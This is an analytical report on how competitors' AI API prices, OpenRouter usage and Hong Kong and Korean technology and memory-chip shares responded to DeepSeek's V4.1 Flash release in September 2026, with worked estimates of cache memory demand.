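Bloomberg's *China's Deepseek Unveils V4.1-Flash Model* (2026) described the release as part of an "intensifying price battle" between Chinese open-weight models and American ones. Several price cuts followed within three weeks. The models involved must have been in development long before 10 September, since 12 days is too short to train one. But companies can change prices as late as launch day, so the cuts could still have been a response to the release.

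OpenAI's price cut for GPT-6 Luna fits the claim best. The new rates are just below DeepSeek's off-peak rates for new input and output. Halving the old output rate would have matched DeepSeek's $0.60, but OpenAI chose $0.50. This could be a coincidence, because $0.50 also makes output five times as expensive as new input, the same ratio as for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI said improvements to caching and inference (running the model) had allowed the cuts, and a spokesperson told Franzen the prices were permanent.

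GPT-6 Sol looks more like a response to Anthropic. It costs the same as Sonnet 5, and OpenAI released it 90 minutes after Opus 5.5, as The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026) reported. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), a summary of the announcement, compares Sol with Claude models on five tests. A week later, OpenAI halved the cached rate with GPT-6.1 Sol, matching the discount on Opus 5.5.

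Output from Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released after V4.1 Flash, still costs 33 times as much as V4.1 Flash's off-peak output. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reported price cuts of 20 per cent for new input, output and cache writes, and 60 per cent for cache reads. Anthropic said the price reflects the new model's need for less computing power than Opus 5. The company had already cut the cached rate on Fable, so it was probably continuing an existing policy.

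Google released the half-price Gemini 3.7 Flash in August, too early to be a response to DeepSeek's September release. Franzen's two September lists show the same price for it, and both show that price doubling on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reported in October that Google also planned to raise the introductory price of Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December, to $4 for input and $20 for output. Google would be unlikely to schedule two price increases if it felt forced to match DeepSeek.

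On 10 September, Franzen listed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Pro at $1 for input and $3 for output. By 22 September, the list had MiMo-V2.6-Pro instead, at $0.435 and $0.87, a cut of 57 and 71 per cent. The smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash costs $0.14 and $0.28, the same as DeepSeek charged for V4 Flash until mid-August. Xiaomi therefore seems to set its prices with DeepSeek in mind, though it may have chosen these prices before V4.1 Flash came out.

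**Meta, MiniMax and Z.ai.** Their rates were the same on both lists, so they made no visible response in the first 12 days.

Tencent has its own models, but it added V4.1 Flash to its coding tools WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy on release day, with a two-week discount, 刘 reported. It is also a large investor in DeepSeek, so it gains if the model does well.

GPT-6 Luna and Xiaomi's new models are therefore the only plausible responses to V4.1 Flash in particular. The evidence is that their prices are close to DeepSeek's, which suggests a response but doesn't show why the companies chose those prices.

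### Other reasons for prices to fall

**Serving costs are falling for everyone.** The chip cost of running V4.1 Flash on one type of chip fell by about two-thirds between September and October. If competitors' costs fell at a similar rate, they could have cut prices without any pressure from DeepSeek. Woolf cites figures from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, as showing that the average cost per token had fallen to 43.3 per cent of its April level by October.

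Lower prices can also increase a company's income. Total spending through Vercel rose over the same period, so customers must have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. OpenAI argued the day after the July cut that customers find more work worth giving AI when it gets cheaper. Higher income alone could be a reason to cut prices, particularly for a company preparing to go public, as OpenAI and Anthropic both were.

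**Chinese developers compete with each other.** V4.1 Flash's peak rates for new input and output match those of MiniMax-M3 and the promotional rates for LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. DeepSeek may have set its prices for the Chinese working day to match those of its domestic competitors. Z.ai and Alibaba charge much more, and their customers can switch to DeepSeek as easily as OpenAI's can.

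**The most expensive models have kept their list prices.** Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out in the first days of September at $10 for new input and $50 for output, the same as Fable 5 in June. But running an agent costs much less on Fable 5.1 because cached input is cheaper. Woolf estimates the saving at 70 to 75 per cent. In the session of 100 calls it is 56 per cent, because new input and output, which didn't get cheaper, make up a quarter of the original bill.

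According to Bloomberg, Artificial Analysis says that models neither cheaper than DeepSeek's nor clearly better are in the DeepSeek "death zone". Pricing since July mostly fits this idea. OpenAI brought Luna's price close to DeepSeek's, while Anthropic kept charging far more for models that do better on difficult work. Companies in between, such as Z.ai, have the most to lose. But the idea doesn't depend on V4.1 Flash. On 30 August, before the model came out, *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) linked the American price cuts to Chinese progress.

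### Are customers switching?

Developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models run by many hosts, have moved much of their work to Chinese models, but most of that shift came before September. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a July Bloomberg figure that these models handled about 60 per cent of the tokens American companies used on the platform. GuruFocus estimated the share at 63 per cent in the first week of July, up from less than 10 per cent a year earlier.

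Use of DeepSeek's models has kept growing. *DeepSeek V4 Flash hailed as 'Ferrari at bicycle prices'* (Shen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that V4 Flash processed 7.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of its official release, more than any other model. V4.1 Flash reached 59.2 trillion in the week of 9 November. These figures are totals rather than shares, so they don't show how much of the growth DeepSeek took from competitors.

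A rising share doesn't prove that customers are switching either. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March to more than half, while total tokens nearly tripled. If the share rose from 10 to 50 per cent as the total tripled, then for every 100 tokens customers used in March, the number going to other models would have risen from 90 to 150. American models could therefore have lost share even as their use grew. Much of the new use may be for tasks that nobody would have paid a higher price to automate.

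A developer's share of tokens is also a poor guide to its income. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic had about 12 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. On average, its customers paid about seven times as much per token as other developers' customers.

OpenRouter's figures leave out most of the market:

- Companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, don't appear in them. Neither do people with a ChatGPT or Claude subscription.
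- Asplund notes that there are other gateways, such as Vercel's, and that some large companies route requests through their own systems.
- Companies that run open weights on their own machines don't appear either, which means the figures miss some use of Chinese models.

OpenRouter's figures leave out much of V4 Flash's usage. According to Shen, the coding harness OpenCode reported that the model handled 8 trillion tokens there in a single day around the start of August, more than it processed on OpenRouter in a whole week.

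OpenRouter users can change models by editing one line of text, and many use it to compare prices. They probably switch much more readily than a large company with a yearly contract and an approved list of suppliers. The 60 per cent figure therefore can't be applied to American business as a whole.

### American open-weight models

American developers have also begun to offer cheap models with open weights. Thinking Machines released Inkling Small in the same week as DeepSeek's V4-Flash-0731. Inkling Small scored 40 points on Artificial Analysis' index, ten fewer than V4-Flash-0731.

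Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Ergo on two coding tests.

Ergo probably doesn't undercut V4.1 Flash. In Artificial Analysis' tests, a task at maximum effort cost 22 times as much on Opus 5 as on V4.1 Flash at peak rates. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that Opus 5.5 costs 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads, which would make it about 13 times as expensive as V4.1 Flash. A model that costs a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 would still be about 30 per cent more expensive than V4.1 Flash at peak rates, and more than twice as expensive off-peak.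 This estimate is rough because it combines results from different tests.

However, buyers may have a stronger reason than price to choose Ergo. Federal civilian agencies can no longer buy DeepSeek's products, so their suppliers may need an open-weight model from elsewhere, even if it costs more.

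## Why did technology shares move on the release?

Investors said that DeepSeek's cheap tokens threaten the income of other model developers, and that a smaller KV cache could reduce demand for memory chips. The threat to income probably explains part of the fall in MiniMax and Z.ai shares, although both were already dropping before the release. Concern about memory demand explains little of the fall in Samsung and SK hynix, which came on a day when oil prices and bond yields were pushing most Korean shares down.

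### Model developers in Hong Kong

Bloomberg reported on 10 September that MiniMax and Z.ai had fallen more than 8 per cent and Alibaba more than 2 per cent. Z.ai, which trades under its Chinese name Zhipu, closed down more than 10 per cent, according to 第一财经's *港股收盘｜恒指跌1.27% 智谱跌超10%* (2026). The Hang Seng Index of large Hong Kong companies closed down 1.27 per cent at 24,954.47.

| September | Hang Seng Tech Index | Z.ai | MiniMax | Alibaba |
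|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8th, 14:20 | – | down over 12% | down over 8% | – |
| 9th, close | down 0.76% | down | down over 3% | up slightly |
| 10th, 10:15 | down over 2% | down over 6% | down over 5% | – |
| **10th, close** | **4,330.49, down 2.04%** | **down over 10%** | **down over 8%** | **down over 2%** |
| 11th, close | 4,320.57, down 0.23% | down over 3% | down over 7% | up |
| 15th, early afternoon | – | down over 7% | down over 7% | – |
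| 17th, close | 4,310.74, down 0.34% | up over 2% | up over 7% | down over 1% |

The falls began before the release. On 8 September, Zhipu fell more than 12% and MiniMax more than 8%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股应用软件股持续大幅走低，智谱跌超12%，MiniMax跌超8%* (2026). Yicai Global's *DeepSeek’s New Model Shows Significantly Improved Performance in Internal Beta Testing* (2026) reported that DeepSeek announced its test of V4.1 Flash that day and promised lower costs. The shares may have dropped before that news came out.

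Investors may have reacted more to the model itself, which did better than V4 Pro and Kimi K3 in most of DeepSeek's tests, than to its lower prices. DeepSeek's price cut was public by 9:08 on 9 September, before the market opened, so if prices had been the main worry, the largest fall should have come that day. But MiniMax lost only a little over 3 per cent (杜, 2026, *港股高开低走，科网股涨跌不一！“AI双雄”齐跌，MINIMAX跌超3%；百度、阿里、B站上涨｜港股收盘*).

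Z.ai's shares had fallen 29.58 per cent since the start of the month by midday on 10 September, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek调价引余震 智谱月内跌幅接近30%* (2026). They fell only 7.88 per cent on the morning of the release, so they had already lost about 24 per cent in the first nine days of September.

### Did investors fear cheaper competition?

If DeepSeek forces a competitor to halve its API prices, the competitor has to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same income. Z.ai has more to lose than MiniMax, because GLM-5.3 costs seven to nine times as much as V4.1 Flash off-peak for new input and output, while MiniMax-M3 costs twice as much. This fits the share prices on the day of the release, when Z.ai fell more than MiniMax, but MiniMax fell more than Z.ai the next day.

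Trading on 11 September gives some support to this explanation. Alibaba and Tencent, which earn most of their money from other businesses, rose while MiniMax and Z.ai kept falling, as 杜 (2026) reported in *港股收跌，“AI双雄”继续跌，MiniMax跌超7%！腾讯、阿里、美团、小米齐涨｜港股收盘*.

The release explains other share moves less well. Manycore, which makes design software, and Unisound, which specialises in speech recognition, each fell about 10 per cent on 10 September (钛媒体's *港股收评：恒生指数跌1.27%，恒生科技指数跌2.04%*, 2026). Cheaper models should reduce costs for companies like these, although they could also make the companies' products easier to copy. Tencent was down nearly 2 per cent at midday (第一财经's *港股午盘｜恒指跌1.29% 智谱跌近8%*, 2026), even though it is DeepSeek's largest outside investor. Investors therefore seem to have been selling technology shares in general.

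Events other than the release could have moved technology shares. Oil prices were rising because of tensions in the Middle East, and US agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. In a headline on 10 September, the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 attributed a sharp fall in Alibaba's shares to that accusation.

The investment bank Jefferies called V4.1 Flash good value but still rated MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent "buy", according to 中金在线's *富瑞：DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash性价比突出…* (2026). Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell more than 7 per cent again during trading on 15 September (东方财富网's *港股大模型“双雄”齐跳水，智谱、MINIMAX均跌超7%*, 2026). They regained some of their losses on 17 September, the fifth trading day after the release (第一财经's *港股收盘｜恒指跌0.44% MINIMAX涨超7%*, 2026). The Hang Seng Tech Index fell only another 0.5 per cent over those five days.

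### Memory makers in Seoul

Shares in Samsung Electronics and SK hynix barely moved on the day of the release, then fell by 3.53 and 2.21 per cent respectively the next day. The two companies are the largest makers of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM and ordinary servers. The table gives their closing share prices in won.

| Date | Kospi index | Samsung | SK hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | 7,033.92 | 269,000 | 1.85 million |
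| 11 September | 6,909.91 | 259,500 | 1.81 million |
| 15 September | 6,627.26 | 248,500 | 1.69 million |
| 16 September | 6,717.97 | 253,500 | 1.76 million |

The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares end lower on inflation fears* (2026) gives the closing prices for 10 September. The closing prices for 15 September are calculated from the next day's prices and percentage changes in The Korea Herald's *Seoul stocks snap 4-day losing streak on chip bargain hunting* (2026).

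Bloomberg's article *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers' stocks with demand doubts* (Taipei Times, 2026) linked the fall on 11 September to DeepSeek's statement that its models now need less HBM, but also to fears of higher US interest rates. Yonhap's market report that day, *Seoul shares dip 1.76% on rising oil prices, inflation woes* (The Korea Herald, 2026), didn't mention DeepSeek.

There was plenty of other bad news. *KOSPI falls on higher oil prices, global bond yields* (Lee, 2026) reported that oil had passed $100 a barrel and that US producer prices had risen 5.4 per cent in a year, slightly more than expected. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had jumped to 4.96 per cent. Higher yields tend to push share prices down because they make bonds more attractive and borrowing more expensive. South Korea's central bank had also called for closer monitoring of foreign derivatives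 tied to the two chipmakers, which can amplify swings in their shares.

Samsung's shares closed with a larger loss than SK hynix's, which suggests that investors did not mainly fear lower demand for HBM, because SK hynix has long relied more on HBM. In early trading, however, SK hynix had fallen more, by 4 per cent compared with Samsung's 3 (每日经济新闻's *三星电子股价下跌3%，SK海力士股价下跌4%*, 2026).

American technology shares showed no clear reaction either. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes Nvidia and Micron, fell 0.65 per cent on 10 September, its first session after the release. It had fallen 0.64 per cent the day before. Micron, the largest American memory maker, may still have reacted, since a single share can move more than the index.

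### What can one day's trading establish?

One way to estimate the effect of a piece of news is to subtract the move that the market would explain:

unexplained change = change in the share − *β* × change in the index

Here *β* measures how strongly the share usually moves with the index. Z.ai's unexplained fall on 10 September was about 8 percentage points if *β* is 1, and about 6 if *β* is 2.

Whether that is unusual depends on how much the share normally moves. If Z.ai's daily moves, excluding those of the market, followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 per cent (an invented figure), chance would produce a fall of at least 8 points on about one day in 18. The share does move a lot, and earlier headlines from 每日经济新闻 reported a fall of more than 16 per cent on 2 April and a rise of nearly 37 per cent on 13 May.

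For Samsung and SK hynix, the same calculation with a *β* of 1 leaves unexplained falls of 1.8 and 0.5 points. The true figures may be somewhat larger, because the two companies make up much of the Kospi and their own falls pulled the index down. But Bloomberg noted that daily moves of 5 per cent or more were still common for both, so their falls on 11 September were not unusual.

Even an unusually large fall would show only that investors had changed their expectations, not which news changed them or whether the new expectations were right.

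### Does a smaller cache mean less demand for memory?

V4.1 Flash needs about a quarter as much HBM per token of context as V4 Flash. The total HBM used for caches is

sessions held at once × tokens per session × bytes per token

If the last term falls to a quarter of its previous value and sessions stay the same length, total demand falls only if the number of sessions grows less than fourfold.

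| Growth in sessions | Total cache memory compared with before |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Twofold | 50% |
| Fourfold | 100% |
| Eightfold | 200% |

On OpenRouter, weekly use of DeepSeek's Flash models grew more than eightfold between the official release of V4 Flash and early November. If the amount of text held in caches grew at the same rate, the caches would need about twice as much memory as before, even though the same amount of text now takes less. However, some of the growth came from customers who switched from other models, whose caches would have shrunk, and OpenRouter is a small part of the market.

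The weights also need memory, and CSA2 doesn't reduce that. Suppose caches and weights each take up half of a server's HBM. Reducing the cache to a quarter then saves 37.5 per cent of the total, not 75. If an operator has to add servers in proportion to use, each with its own copy of the weights, total HBM demand is back at its old level once use has grown by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × ¼) = 1.6

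If the extra sessions all fit on the existing servers, the factor is 4. In this example, therefore, growth of 1.6 to 4 times would cancel out the saving. V4.1 Flash also has much larger weights than V4 Flash, which lowers the threshold further.

AI chips also come with a fixed amount of HBM, so a smaller cache reduces HBM orders only if operators buy fewer chips or chipmakers put less memory on each one. And DeepSeek moved some of its demand to ordinary server memory, which can hold Engram's tables and which Samsung and SK hynix also make.

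The worry still has some basis because DeepSeek published the design, so other developers can copy it. An operator short of memory rather than computing power could then serve more customers without buying more chips. The saving is larger for SSDs because the persistent cache shrank to about an eighth of its previous size.

Investors made similar arguments at the time. *AI模型稱節省記憶體 三星、SK海力士股價應聲下跌* (葉, 2026) cited analysts who thought the market had focused too narrowly on the cache and that cheaper AI could increase total memory demand. Ha SeokKeun of Eugene Asset Management told Bloomberg that DeepSeek's model could cause concern in the short term, but that new models from companies such as Meta and OpenAI would matter more because they would increase AI use.

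### Nvidia's fall in January 2025

Investors had a similar fear after DeepSeek released R1. On 27 January 2025, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. The shares regained about nine-tenths of the loss within a month, fell again in the spring when new US tariffs hit the whole market, and were back at their earlier price by June. In October 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. The large cloud companies had kept increasing their spending on data centres, so cheaper models didn't reduce demand for Nvidia's chips that year.

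The reaction in September 2026 was much smaller. Samsung and SK hynix together lost about 93 trillion won ($69 billion) of market value on 11 September, less than an eighth of Nvidia's loss. Investors were already worried about cheap AI models on 28 July, when the two Korean companies' shares fell by as much as 9.5 per cent during trading, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026). They were also worried about Nvidia, whose shares had fallen nearly 5 per cent over a possible $250 billion financing deal for an OpenAI project.

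### Memory prices and shares since September

By 23 September, the Kospi was back above its release-day close, at 7,080.92 (Lee, *Investors turn cautious ahead of Chuseok, limiting KOSPI gains to 0.9%*, 2026). Much larger falls followed in November. Samsung and SK hynix dropped around 10 per cent during trading on 6 November as worries about AI data centres spread (Choi, *Samsung, SK hynix slide 10% as AI data center fears spread*, 2026). By 20 November, Samsung was at 183,100 won and SK hynix at 1.113 million won, 32 and 40 per cent below their closes on the day V4.1 Flash came out. *Samsung, SK hynix tumble as analysts split on chip outlook* (Choi, 2026) attributes that day's losses to a fall in American technology shares and fears of an AI bubble.

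Memory price rises had begun to slow before the release. The research company TrendForce had forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise by 90 to 95 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 58 to 63 per cent in the second. For the third, it expected only 13 to 18 per cent, partly because makers of computers and phones could not afford much more, as 王 (2026) reported in *巨额股东回报难挡回调，三星、SK海力士市值较峰值缩水超两成*. New factories were also adding to supply. Two days before the release, the bank UBS still expected the shortage to last until at least 2027.

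By late November, spot prices (what buyers pay for immediate delivery) had fallen for both DRAM and NAND, the memory in SSDs. Contract prices, which matter more for the chipmakers' profits, were still rising. That is hard to reconcile with a collapse in demand, although contract prices usually react more slowly than spot prices.

Analysts disagree about next year. Lee Joo-wan, who had valued Samsung at 70,000 won a share and SK hynix at 200,000, warned that their profits depend on high prices and would suffer if supply grew. KB Securities expects DRAM prices to be 40 per cent higher in 2027 than in 2026, with demand growing by 25 per cent and supply by 18. On those figures, savings that removed 6 per cent of next year's demand would let supply keep up, so more efficient models could affect prices even if total demand still grew. KB doesn't seem to expect such an effect in storage, since it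 forecasts a 54 per cent rise in demand for data-centre SSDs.
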